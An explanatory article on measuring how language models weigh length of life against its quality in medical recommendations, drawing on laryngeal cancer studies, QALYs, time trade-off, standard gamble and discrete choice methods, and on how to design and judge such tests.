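# How language models trade survival against quality of life in medical decisions

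## What does a medical recommendation trade when it lengthens life but makes it worse?

Some medical treatments lengthen a patient's life but make it worse. An operation can remove a tumour but leave the patient unable to speak, and another round of chemotherapy can add months that the patient spends mostly in bed. Anyone recommending for or against such a treatment has to weigh the extra time against the harm. People now ask language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) about these choices, as well as doctors. Any option a model picks implies a tradeoff between length and quality of life, even if its answer doesn't mention one.

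Researchers found an early and fairly clear example of this trade-off in cancer of the larynx, or voice box. *Speech and Survival* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1981) looked at T3 tumours, which have completely immobilised the vocal cords but have not spread to neighbouring structures. About 60 per cent of patients survived three years after a laryngectomy, the surgical removal of the larynx, but they lost normal speech. Radiation left speech normal or nearly normal, but only 30 to 40 per cent of patients survived three years.

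The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 middle and upper managers, about how much they valued a long life and a working voice. They analysed the answers with expected utility theory, in which a chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. On that analysis, about 20 per cent of the volunteers, or roughly seven people, would choose radiation, accepting a much higher chance of dying within three years to keep talking.

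Thirty-seven people is a small sample, and none of them had cancer. In *Speech and Survival*, a letter to the journal four months later, Wise, Fried and colleagues (1982) called the lack of cancer patients a serious flaw, because a person with a dreaded disease is usually anxious or depressed and will decide differently. The objection is fair and limits what the 20 per cent figure can show. It does less to weaken the paper's conclusion that the choice of treatment should depend on patients' attitudes to the quality of their survival as well as its length, because that conclusion requires only that sensible people differ.

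People who have had laryngeal cancer also differ somewhat from healthy people in what they care about. In *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, Upton, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave 151 treated patients 15 hypothetical choices between treatments that varied in seven features, and estimated how much each feature influenced the choices. Swallowing came first at 25.7 per cent, lifespan second at 21.5 per cent, and voice fifth at 9.2 per cent. When the same group ran a similar survey of healthy people, lifespan came first, then voice, then swallowing. Voice, the only aspect of quality of life considered in the 1981 study, may therefore matter less to patients than swallowing.

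Swallowing's top ranking should be read with caution, though, because the survey listed the chance of cure, at 14.0 per cent, separately from lifespan. Someone who wants to live long has reason to care about both, and together they come to 35.5 per cent. All the respondents had also come through treatment with no sign of the cancer returning, so the results leave out the views of patients who died of it.

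### Years, weights and exchange rates

*Survival* can mean either how long a patient can expect to live or the chance of being alive at a stated time. Patients may also care about when the risk of death falls. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer, for whom surgery could offer better five-year survival and a longer life expectancy than radiation but carried an immediate risk of death. The patients were quite averse to that immediate risk, and when the researchers combined this aversion with the survival data, radiation looked like the better plan for several of them.

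*Quality of life* means how good or bad a patient's state of health is to live in, including pain, function and mood. To compare it with years of life, health economists give each state of health a *quality weight*, which is 1 for full health, 0 for being dead, and negative for states that people consider worse than being dead. They get these weights by asking people to value states of health. In *Quality compared to quantity of life in laryngeal cancer*, for example, Hamilton, Bins and colleagues had 114 people value written descriptions of life after a laryngectomy and after chemoradiotherapy (chemotherapy combined with radiation). They used the time trade-off, which finds how many years in full health a person considers as good as a longer time in the worse state.

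Multiplying years by the quality weight gives *quality-adjusted life-years*, or QALYs. Take a patient with two options:

| | Years of life | Quality weight | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Option B | 4 | 0.95 | 3.8 |

On survival alone A is better by two years. On QALYs B is better by 0.2.

A patient who chooses B gives up two years of life to raise the quality weight from 0.6 to 0.95. This trade is an *exchange rate*, the amount of survival a person gives up for a stated gain in quality of life. Someone who followed QALYs strictly would give up as much as about 2.2 of the six years for this gain, because A offers 3.6 QALYs and about 3.8 years at a weight of 0.95 give the same total.

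A small change in how the patient values the worse state can reverse the ranking, even if the disease, the treatments and the survival figures stay the same. If the patient rates that state 0.64 instead of 0.6, A yields 3.84 QALYs and ranks first.

We can also work backwards from a choice to the weights behind it. Suppose a doctor recommends A, which offers six years, over B, which offers four, and gives no reasons. If the doctor considers only years and their quality, they must value a year in A's state at least two-thirds as much as a year in B's. The relative value they place on the two states is an *implicit trade-off*, an exchange rate that choices imply whether or not the chooser states it. A single choice only puts a limit on this rate, so estimating it precisely takes many choices with different numbers.

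The same calculation can be done roughly for cancer of the larynx. Suppose we count only whether the patient is alive after three years, and give life with normal speech a weight of 1. Radiation is then worth 0.3 to 0.4, and surgery is worth 0.6 times the weight of life without normal speech. Radiation scores higher only if that weight is below about 0.5 (using the lower survival figure) or 0.67 (using the higher one). This means losing normal speech would have to remove more than half or more than a third of the value of being alive. Most people would probably think the loss is smaller than that, which fits with only a minority of the 1981 volunteers choosing radiation. The QALY is a contested way to weigh length of life against its quality, but using it requires stating the weight explicitly.

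### Why correct facts do not settle the choice

Any such recommendation depends on beliefs about prognosis, such as the share of patients alive after three years or the chance of needing a feeding tube, and on values, meaning how much each outcome matters to someone. Evidence can show the beliefs to be wrong, but no clinical trial can establish the values. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) trace this separation to medical decision analysis, a field that began in the 1950s and treats probabilities and "utilities" (numbers for the value of outcomes) as separate quantities.

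Laryngeal cancer shows why it matters to separate beliefs about outcomes from values, because the beliefs changed after 1981. The US Department of Veterans Affairs ran a trial that compared surgery plus radiation with chemotherapy followed by radiation. Forastiere (2003) reports that two-year survival was 68 per cent in both groups, and that 64 per cent of the patients on the nonsurgical treatment kept their larynx. If those figures hold for a given patient, the old choice between survival and speech mostly goes away. A patient who wants to live as long as possible and a patient who wants above all to keep talking can choose the same treatment without either changing their priorities.

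Researchers still disagree about whether the figures hold for T3 tumours. Sheahan (2014), in *Management of Advanced Laryngeal Cancer*, points out that nearly half the patients in the trial had vocal cords that still moved, which may have made the nonsurgical treatment look better than it was. A French trial limited to T3 tumours found significantly better survival with immediate surgery. Upton and colleagues, writing twelve years later, say that the two routes may control T3 cancer equally well. A preserved larynx also does not always work. Sheahan cites analyses of chemoradiotherapy trials in head and neck cancer in which around 40 per cent of the patients assessed had severe late side effects, and studies in which as many as a third needed a permanent feeding tube.

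Two doctors with the same values could therefore disagree about a T3 patient because they trust different trials. Similarly, a language model that recommends surgery may be putting a high value on extra years or relying on survival figures from 1981, and the recommendation alone does not show which. To isolate the model's values, a test has to state the prognosis for each option, so that the model is less likely to rely on its own estimates.

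Even when everyone agrees on the prognosis, a doctor who says "have the surgery, because more people survive it" gives an accurate reason but also assumes that survival should decide the matter. Pauker and McNeil (1981) objected that five-year survival and life expectancy, the usual measures of whether a treatment works, ignore patient preferences. A doctor who recommends whatever maximises these measures is in effect assuming that no gain in quality of life is worth any loss of time.

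That assumption does little harm when one option is better in every way. It matters in a *preference-sensitive decision*, a choice between medically reasonable options where the best one depends on what the patient values. By the 1981 figures, choosing a treatment for T3 laryngeal cancer was such a decision.

### Where a model's default could come from

Yu and colleagues raise the problem for language models with two cases about growth hormone. In one, an eight-year-old boy is very short for his age, makes almost no growth hormone and has a mutation that explains why. Treating him is uncontroversial. In the other, a 14-year-old has always been at the 10th percentile for height, and no known mutation or illness explains it. His hormone level peaks below the threshold for a normal result in the United States but above the lower threshold that many other countries use.

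The argument over the older boy is partly about that threshold, and so about beliefs. According to the review, at least as much of it comes from how different people weigh the risks and benefits. A specialist might weigh two years of daily injections and some rare side effects against little or no extra height. The boy might think even two centimetres worth the trouble, and his insurer might disagree.

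Yu and colleagues observe that in 2024 a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 would have had a "default recommendation" for this boy. A *default* is what a model recommends when the prompt doesn't include the patient's preferences. Developers first train a large language model, a program that generates text, to predict the next word across a huge collection of writing. They then adjust it using example answers written by people and people's rankings of the model's own answers. If the writing leaned towards prolonging life, or the people ranking the answers preferred those that recommended more treatment, the finished model could lean the same way without anyone having chosen that.

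This describes how a default could arise, but it is not evidence that models lean in either direction. The number of people involved can be small. For InstructGPT, an earlier model, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, whom it had screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. That screening does not settle how many years of life a patient should give up to keep their voice.

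Instructions can also override a model's default. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to respond to the older boy's case as his doctor, his insurer and his parents. As the doctor it strongly requested treatment, as the insurer it refused to pay, and as the parents it gently discouraged their son. Much of this difference came from the prompts, because Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write a letter seeking approval as the doctor and one discouraging the boy as the parents. It was free to decide only as the insurer. The results are good evidence that a user can steer a model towards one party's interests, but they show little about what GPT-4 would have said without a role. The case also weighs height against injections and side effects, with no years of life at stake, so it is only an analogy for trading survival against quality of life.

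Defaults matter more as more people consult chatbots. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29 per cent use AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice at least once a month, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. The question covered any health concern, however minor, so the share who ask about a choice like the one in laryngeal cancer is surely much smaller.

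### Advising, predicting and dividing care

This trade-off can arise when a model advises a patient, predicts how people would choose, or divides care among several patients. Its answer in one task may differ from its answer in another.

A model could correctly predict that about a fifth of healthy volunteers would choose radiation over a laryngectomy, and still recommend surgery to every patient who asked. But predictions about what patients would choose may still influence advice. *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, a study of patients and health care providers, found that 20 per cent of patients would give up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life, while 46 per cent of providers thought that their patients would do so. The gap between these percentages is not a simple measure of the providers' error, because the first counts patients and the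 second counts providers' opinions about patients. The paper nevertheless raises the possibility that this belief affects how readily doctors recommend treatments that spare the larynx.

Choosing between two patients raises a different moral problem from choosing between two options for one patient, even when the numbers are the same. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients. One would gain six years at a weight of 0.6 (3.6 QALYs), and the other would gain four years at 0.95 (3.8 QALYs). A single patient offered both options could give up two years in return for better health, or refuse the exchange. Here one patient gets the treatment and the other gets nothing, and neither can consent on the other's behalf. A model's recommendation of B to a single patient therefore doesn't establish which of these two patients it would treat.

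## How can the trade-off be measured from a model's answers?

Health economists have several methods for measuring how a person weighs length of life against its quality, and researchers can use most of them on a language model. They can ask the model directly for the quality weight it gives a state of health, or they can offer it choices and infer the weight from what it chooses. The methods don't always give the same result, so two researchers testing the same model could report different weights for the same state of health.

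### Asking for the weights

The simplest method is to ask the model directly, for example to rate life without a larynx on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health), or to split 100 points between living longer and living better. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) borrows a distinction from economics that applies to such answers. A model's *stated preferences* are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its *revealed preferences* are the pattern in its decisions about concrete cases. A patient who asks whether to have an operation is asking about a concrete case, so stated preferences are useful only if they predict revealed ones.

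The weights a model says it gives to different factors partly predict its choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on the choices of 100 characters. One of them, Macbeth, chose between condos that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew each character's weights at random and left them out of the training examples, so the model could not guess them from common sense. They then estimated the weights behind the model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked it what weights it was using. The two sets correlated at 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the reported weights accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights behind the choices. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

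Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the design with the open Qwen3 models and saved copies during training. Early in training, the largest model's choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later in the same run, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. Two versions of a model can therefore choose in nearly the same way but differ greatly in how well they describe how they choose, and a reader who saw only their reports could not tell which version was which.

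Most of the Qwen3 models also gave better-than-chance reports before any of this training. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. This is a concern for medical tests because nearly everyone agrees that pain is bad and a longer life is good. A model could describe its priorities fairly well by repeating common opinion and still be wrong about how many months of life it would give up to avoid a given amount of pain.

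The result also depends on whether the model has to pick a side. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B correlated at about 0.2. When the researchers accepted "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When they accepted such answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few firm choices were left.

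For a preference-sensitive decision, "it depends on the patient" is often the best answer to an abstract question, and a researcher who makes the model give a number may record a preference the model doesn't have. Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, but this did not reliably make its choices match the ranking. These experiments dealt with household purchases and moral dilemmas, so they don't measure the gap between stated rankings and choices for survival against quality of life, but they are a good reason to look at what a model chooses.

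### Time trade-off

In a time trade-off, the chooser compares two lives, and the length of one is changed until the chooser has no preference between them. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) describes the version that became the core of a standard protocol for valuing health. Life B is ten years with certain health problems, followed by death. Life A also starts at ten years, but in full health. An interviewer asks which life the person prefers, changes the number of healthy years, and asks again.

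Suppose the person ends up indifferent between 6.5 healthy years and 10 years with the problems. A healthy year has a weight of 1, so a year with the problems has a weight of 6.5 ÷ 10 = 0.65.

A short program can interview a language model. It sends the two lives as a vignette, records the model's choice, changes the number of healthy years and sends a fresh prompt. The vignette can describe any condition. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, for example, used the time trade-off to value written vignettes about a disease that makes the skin blister.

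Some states are so bad that people would give up all ten healthy years to avoid them, which shows only that the weight is zero or less. For these states, Janssen and colleagues put ten healthy years before the ten bad years in Life B and shorten Life A, which starts at ten healthy years. Someone who is indifferent between the two lives when Life A is down to four years gives the bad state a weight of (4 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.6.

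*Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* used an older procedure, which compared immediate death with ten years of life, made up of time in the bad state followed by *x* healthy years. The weight was −*x* ÷ (10 − *x*), so a person who needed 9.75 healthy years to make up for three months in the bad state would get a weight of −39. Researchers then had to compress such numbers into a sensible range. Anyone comparing a model's negative weights with published human ones therefore has to check which formula produced them.

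The time trade-off also assumes that every year counts equally. If a chooser discounts future years at 5 per cent a year, indifference at 6.5 healthy years implies a weight of about 0.70 rather than 0.65, because the 3.5 years they gave up were the last ones, which they valued least.

Reluctance to lose years has the opposite effect. It makes a chooser insist on more healthy years before accepting the shorter life, so the calculated weight comes out too high. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) describes the usual weights as biased upwards on balance. Researchers should check whether a language model discounts, or treats lost years as worse than forgone ones, before applying the human corrections to its answers.

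Answers are harder to interpret when a chooser won't trade at all. Two of the 99 students in a Dutch experiment refused to give up any life years, and the researchers had to exclude them. A model that always recommended the longer life would probably be following a rule about prolonging life, but it would get a weight of 1 for every health state, as if severe pain were as good as full health.

People's answers also shift with how researchers set up the task. In earlier versions that offered extra healthy time from the start, people gave up more time when they were offered more. Even in the improved version, 60 per cent of participants found it hard to say exactly where the two lives became equal. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, argue that people construct their weights when asked rather than having a set ready-made. If that is true of people, a language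 model may not have a stable weight either.

### Standard gamble

The standard gamble replaces lost years with a risk of death. The choice is between living in the impaired state for certain and taking a treatment that gives full health for the same length of time with probability *p*, but otherwise kills the patient at once. The researcher varies *p* until the chooser is indifferent, and that probability is the weight. A chooser who is indifferent at *p* = 0.65 would accept a 35 per cent risk of death to remove the impairment. The gamble is then worth 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.65, so the impaired state is also worth 0.65.

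The calculation is right only if the chooser multiplies values by probabilities, as expected utility theory prescribes. Someone who dreads an immediate risk of death, like the lung cancer patients in the 1978 interviews, will demand a higher *p* before taking the treatment. The calculation then overstates how satisfied they are with their health, because their caution about the risk has raised *p*.

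Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured how much difference this makes. They asked the Dutch students mentioned above to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years to live, and valued the same three states with both methods:

| State of health | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.665 | 0.75 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain or discomfort | 0.605 | 0.706 |
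| Severe pain, moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight problems with self-care | 0.39 | 0.518 |

The gamble gave a higher weight than the other method every time, by 0.085 to 0.128. To find out why, the researchers measured each student's attitudes to losses and probabilities. The typical student counted a lost year about twice as heavily as a gained one, and tended to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Once the researchers corrected for these tendencies, the two methods gave the mildest state weights of 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the differences between the methods remained statistically significant. However, the corrected weights were much lower than the original weights from either method, and Lipman and colleagues say the corrected weights need further checking.

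If a loss-averse chooser takes the certain option as their starting point, counts losses double and judges probabilities accurately, the weight is *p* ÷ (*p* + 2(1 − *p*)). In our example, where *p* = 0.65, this gives 0.65 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.48. The same answer could therefore mean a weight of 0.65 or 0.48, depending on the chooser's attitude to risk.

A language model might have a similar problem. Developers train models to be careful about dangerous advice, so a model could plausibly reject any treatment with a sizeable chance of immediate death, however bad the alternative. Running both methods on the same vignettes would help to detect this, because a high weight from the gamble and a low weight from the time trade-off would suggest caution about risk. The gamble is still useful because many real treatments carry an immediate risk, and a weight that includes the model's caution may predict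 its advice about an operation better than one that leaves it out.

### Discrete choice experiments with duration

In a discrete choice experiment, the chooser sees many pairs of options with systematically varied features and picks one from each pair, without having to find a point of indifference. If length of life is one of the features, researchers can calculate quality weights from the choices.

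*Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* (Bansback, Hole and colleagues, 2014) described each life by its length (1, 5 or 10 years) and its health state on a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L. The questionnaire grades mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression on five levels each, which makes 3,125 possible states. No survey could cover every pair of lives, so the researchers used a statistical procedure to select 120 informative pairs, and 1,799 people in the UK answered 15 questions each.

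Leaving out the details, researchers fit a formula like this one to the picks:

V = αT + βxT

V is the value of an option and T is the number of years. For a single health problem, x is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. So α is the value of a healthy year, and β is the change in that value when the patient has the problem, which should be negative. Logistic regression finds the α and β that best fit the choices, assuming that people choose the option with the higher V more often when the gap in V is larger.

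Suppose the result is α = 0.40 and β = −0.14. A healthy year is worth 0.40, and a year with the problem is worth 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26. The quality weight is 0.26/0.40 = 0.65, which is the same as 1 + β/α. Ten years with the problem are worth 2.6, the same as 6.5 healthy years, which matches the indifference point from the time trade-off. If the alternative is only four healthy years, worth 1.6, the formula predicts that people would pick the ten years with the problem about 73 per cent of the time.

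These invented numbers are close to real ones. *Developing an Australian utility value set*, a study of children's dental health, estimated 0.425 for a year of life and −0.153 for the third level of pain, which gives a weight of about 0.64. The same method can also give a weight below zero. If β were −0.50 in the invented example, the weight would be −0.25, and each year with the problem would be worth less than nothing.

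The formula multiplies the health problem by the years, and a simpler formula that leaves this out can mislead. In V = αT + βx, with α = 0.40 and β = −1.4, the problem lowers V by 1.4 however long it lasts, which is equivalent to losing 3.5 healthy years. Under this formula, someone facing ten years with the problem would swap them for 6.5 healthy years, and the weight again looks like 0.65. But someone facing five years would swap them for only 1.5, which implies a weight of 0.30, and someone facing three years would rather be dead. The estimate of 3.5 years may describe choices near the durations in the test, but it can't be used as a quality weight.

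If the options don't mention survival at all, the choices show only how bad the health problems are relative to one another. *Immediate Death* (Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues, 2025) explains that placing such results on the scale from dead to full health requires extra information. A similar problem arises when a test mentions survival but rarely varies it within a pair, because α cancels out of the comparison when both lives last equally long. In the UK survey, only 18 of the 120 pairs offered lives of different lengths, so only those 18 carried information about the value of a healthy year. A researcher interested mainly in survival would want more such pairs.

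The fuller formula still assumes that every year counts equally. On that assumption, Pullenayegum and colleagues got a weight of −1.03 for the worst possible state, using data from 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago. When their analysis allowed for people valuing later years less, the same choices gave −0.54, close to the −0.6 from time trade-off interviews there. Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, note that earlier studies of this kind had rejected the assumption that people trade years for health at a constant rate.

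The assumption did roughly hold in *Valuing SF-6Dv2 Using a Discrete Choice Experiment in a General Population*, a Quebec study that estimated a separate value for each duration and found that the values rose in a fairly straight line. Anyone testing a language model can run the same check if the test includes at least three durations.

### From one choice to a switch point

A single recommendation gives much less information than any of these methods. If a model prefers six years in state A to four years in state B, we learn only that A's weight is more than two thirds of B's, as in the earlier example of the doctor. A's weight could be 70 per cent of B's, equal to it, or higher, so the choice doesn't show whether the model considers B the better state.

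Changing the number of years narrows this down. Suppose the researcher keeps B at four years and shortens A step by step:

| Years in A | Years in B | Model picks | A's weight divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | A | above 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | A | above 0.80 |
| 4.5 | 4 | A | above 0.89 |
| 4.25 | 4 | B | below 0.94 |

The *switch point* lies between 4.25 and 4.5 years, and the ratio of the weights lies between 0.89 and 0.94. The researcher needs to know one of the two weights to calculate the other. If B is full health, its weight is 1, so the ratio equals A's quality weight and the exercise is a time trade-off.

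To ask fewer questions, researchers often halve the remaining range after each answer. Over 20 years, four halvings leave a gap of 1.25 years, or about 0.06 on the quality scale. This works badly if an early answer is a mistake, because all later questions then fall in the wrong half. Querying a language model costs little, so a researcher can test the whole list of durations in random order. This also shows whether the model switches between A and B only once as the duration shortens. If it picks A at six years, B at five and A again at 4.5, no single weight explains its choices.

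### When every answer is the same

The calculation for choice experiments works because people's answers vary. A survey pools hundreds of people who disagree, and any one person may be inconsistent when two options seem almost equally good. A language model can give the same answer to the same question almost every time. Experiments often set the model's *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer, to zero, as Plunkett and colleagues did in their tests.

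Suppose a model chooses between ten years with a health problem and some number of healthy years. It always takes the ten years when the alternative is six healthy years or fewer, and always takes the healthy years when there are seven or more. Any weight between 0.6 and 0.7 for a year with the problem, relative to a healthy year, fits all these answers.

Logistic regression finds the α and β that make the observed answers most probable. In the question with six healthy years, the model always picked the ten. With a weight of 0.65 and α = 0.40, the formula gives that pick a probability of only 55 per cent. Making both coefficients ten times larger raises it to 88 per cent, and making them a hundred times larger raises it to almost 100. Larger coefficients always fit better, so no finite estimate is best. Statisticians call this *separation*.

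Software may return an error, or enormous coefficients with even larger margins of error. It may also return a plausible ratio of about 0.65, which is more misleading because it is only the midpoint between the two nearest durations in the test. If the questions had used five and seven years instead, the same model could have appeared to have a weight of 0.6. The answers show only that the weight is between 0.6 and 0.7.

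Asking more questions between six and seven years will narrow the range. Repeating the same question at temperature zero won't, because the model will mostly give the same answer. At a higher temperature, the answers can split near the switch point, with the model picking one option 70 times out of 100, for example, and logistic regression can use that split. The researcher should then report the temperature, since it affects the size of the coefficients. The researcher can also add a penalty for large coefficients, which keeps them finite, but their size then depends partly on the penalty chosen.

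### When the model uses its own prognosis

All these formulas use the number of years given in the vignette. But a language model has also learned a lot about how long patients with various diseases live, and it may base its answer on that.

Suppose a vignette describes a patient who would live ten years with severe heart failure, but the model answers as if the patient would live for five. Its answers show no preference between this outcome and four healthy years. The researcher calculates a weight of 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 and concludes that the model gives life with heart failure a low value. But the model's answers were based on five years with heart failure, so the weight behind them was 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Repeating the question would not reveal the mistake, because the model could answer the same way every time.

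People have a similar difficulty. Devlin and colleagues report that survey respondents often run into combinations of health problems that seem unrealistic and that they can't imagine living with. Bansback and colleagues told their respondents to assume that they would get no relief or treatment, have no other health problems, and die swiftly and painlessly when the time was up. The same instructions are worth giving to a language model, although it may not follow them.

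A researcher can test whether the model relies on its own prognosis instead of the stated survival. One way is to present the same years and symptoms with and without the name of the disease. If the weight on survival drops when the words "heart failure" appear, the model is probably using its own prognosis or some other association with the name. Another way is to change only the stated survival. A model that picks the same option at five years and at 15 may be ignoring the figure. The researcher can also ask the model, in a separate prompt, how long it expects each patient to live, though this is a self-report too.

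### Designing the test

Some of these problems are easy to prevent if the vignette gives the length of life, the state of health and the chance of each outcome for both options, in the same format. If it describes the side effects of surgery in detail but omits those of radiation, the model's answer will depend on assumptions about radiation that the researcher can't know.

The order of the options should be random, because a model may favour whichever comes first. Pullenayegum and colleagues randomised the order for their human respondents. An extra constant in the UK survey's formula can measure any preference for the left or right option, and it should be zero if there is no such preference. With a language model, the researcher can also show every pair in both orders and count how often the model's choice changes.

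*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends running each case several times, keeping the model version, temperature and other settings fixed throughout the study. It also suggests sending each case as a separate request with no memory of the others. Separate requests matter a lot for measuring switch points, because a model that can see its earlier answers may stick to them to be consistent.

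Real patients seldom ask a chatbot to reply with "A" or "B". A more realistic test lets the model answer in its own words, then sorts the answers into those that recommend A, recommend B, leave the decision open or refuse. Mahajan and colleagues had a second language model do the sorting. McKinney and colleagues advise using more than one model to sort and having people check a sample. The results should report answers that leave the decision open separately. If a model recommends surgery in 30 cases out of 100, radiation in ten, and asks what the patient wants in the other 60, then "75 per cent chose surgery" would be misleading because it leaves out those 60 cases.

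Every test should also include some pairs where one option is better in every respect, such as six years with mild pain against four years with severe pain. No weighting of survival and quality of life justifies choosing the worse option, so a model that chooses it has misread the question or is answering a different one. People often fail such checks. In the Dutch experiment, 29 of the 97 remaining students gave a health state a lower value than another that was worse on at least one dimension and better on none.

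Failures don't always distort the result. The Australian dental study repeated its analysis without the 76 of its 1,201 respondents who had got such a question wrong, and again without the 280 who had answered a repeated question inconsistently. The weight for the third level of pain stayed at about 0.64 both times. Those respondents were a minority, and their mistakes mostly added noise. When a single language model keeps failing, there are no other respondents' answers to offset its mistakes, and the researcher has little reason to trust the weights calculated from its remaining answers.

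## By what standards can the trade-off be judged?

Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives life without a larynx a quality weight of 0.7. To judge whether that is too high or too low, the researcher needs a standard to compare it with. The standard could be what the patient wants, what medical ethics requires, what the public thinks or what doctors do, and these can conflict for the same patient.

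### The patient's own values

In shared decision-making, the doctor explains the options and their likely outcomes, the patient explains what matters to them, and they decide together. By this standard, no single exchange rate between survival and quality of life is correct for everyone. If a patient would give up three of ten years to get their voice back, a year without it is worth 0.7 of a year with it to them. That weight would be wrong for a patient who would give up six.

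If a patient can't speak for themselves, relatives or doctors should use *substituted judgement*, asking what the patient would have chosen rather than what they themselves would choose in the patient's place. If they know too little about the patient to answer, they usually fall back on the patient's best interests, and then need another way to weigh a longer life against a better one.

Relatives don't always choose what the patient would. *Preferences for End-of-Life Care Among Patients With Terminal Cancer in China* (Leng, Maitland and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which relatives often preferred more aggressive cancer treatment than patients did. Compassion in Dying, a British campaign charity, reports that one in four people say the last close friend or relative they lost received treatment that person would not have wanted, though the bereaved may be wrong about what the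 dying person wanted.

Sometimes the family knows the patient's wishes and overrides them. An article in InSight+, the online magazine of the *Medical Journal of Australia*, describes an elderly patient with pneumonia who had refused life-prolonging treatment in advance. The family agreed to intensive care anyway because they thought it was good medical practice. Judged only by survival, the treatment succeeded, and the patient recovered to roughly their earlier health. But the patient stayed angry, because they had seen the pneumonia as a chance to die before a worse decline.

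Patients' wishes can also change. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* (Kenny, Street and Hall, 2025) cites evidence that, as their disease progresses, patients change their minds about where they want to be cared for and die. How patients are asked about their wishes matters too. *Quality Versus Quantity of Life* criticises the common habit of asking patients near the end of life to choose between a longer life through aggressive treatment and a better one through comfort care.

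Asking people to choose between quality and length of life can hide how many value both equally. In *Do Not Let it Be the Last*, 85.9 per cent of 177 respondents at a primary care clinic preferred quality of life to quantity. *Social and clinical determinants of preferences and their achievement* covered 138 older people receiving palliative care (care aimed at comfort rather than cure) in London, Dublin and New York, who could also answer that both mattered equally. Of these, 54 per cent put quality first, 39 per cent said both mattered equally and 3 per cent put a longer life first. The two groups differed in health, so the wording can't explain the whole difference in results. Neither survey measured how much time people would give up for better quality of life, so even the 85.9 per cent could differ widely on that.

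### Four principles and no ranking

The best-known framework in medical ethics, often called principlism, comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). It has four principles. *Autonomy* means respecting the decisions of people who can make them. *Beneficence* means doing good for the patient, and *nonmaleficence* means not harming them. *Justice* means distributing benefits, burdens and costs fairly, which matters most when patients compete for scarce care.

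Beauchamp and Childress don't rank their four principles. Each principle is binding unless another outweighs it in a given case, and someone has to judge when that happens. A fixed ranking would give odd results. If avoiding harm always came first, surgeons could hardly operate, and if patients' wishes always came first, a surgeon might have to perform a useless operation on request.

The four principles do not settle the 1981 choice between laryngectomy and radiation. Beneficence supports surgery because more patients survive, but it also supports radiation because patients keep their speech. Nonmaleficence counts against removing a working voice. It may also count against radiation because more patients die, although the cancer would cause those deaths, and some people would call that a failure to help rather than a harm. Autonomy supports whichever treatment the patient wants. Two doctors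 could apply all four principles carefully and recommend different treatments, because none of the principles specifies how many years of life a voice is worth.

Researchers can still estimate the relative weights someone's choices give to each principle, called a *value profile*. But a value profile can't replace an exchange rate, because a longer life and a better life are both benefits to the patient. Two doctors could give beneficence the same weight and still disagree about how many months a patient should give up to avoid pain.

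### What the public thinks

A health service that compares many treatments needs one set of quality weights for all its patients, and it usually gets them by interviewing the public. Much of this work uses the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire described earlier, which defines 3,125 health states. A *value set* gives each state a quality weight.

Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, produced a set of health-state values for England. Interviewers visited randomly selected addresses, and 996 adults each completed ten time trade-offs and seven choices between pairs of health states. The pairs gave no durations, so only the time trade-offs could place the states on the scale from dead to full health. The time trade-offs covered 86 states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest.

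The finished value set calculates a person's weight by subtracting an amount for each health problem from 1. For someone with slight problems walking, moderate problems with self-care, slight problems with usual activities, severe pain and extreme anxiety or depression, the weight is 1 − (0.058 + 0.080 + 0.050 + 0.276 + 0.289) = 0.247.

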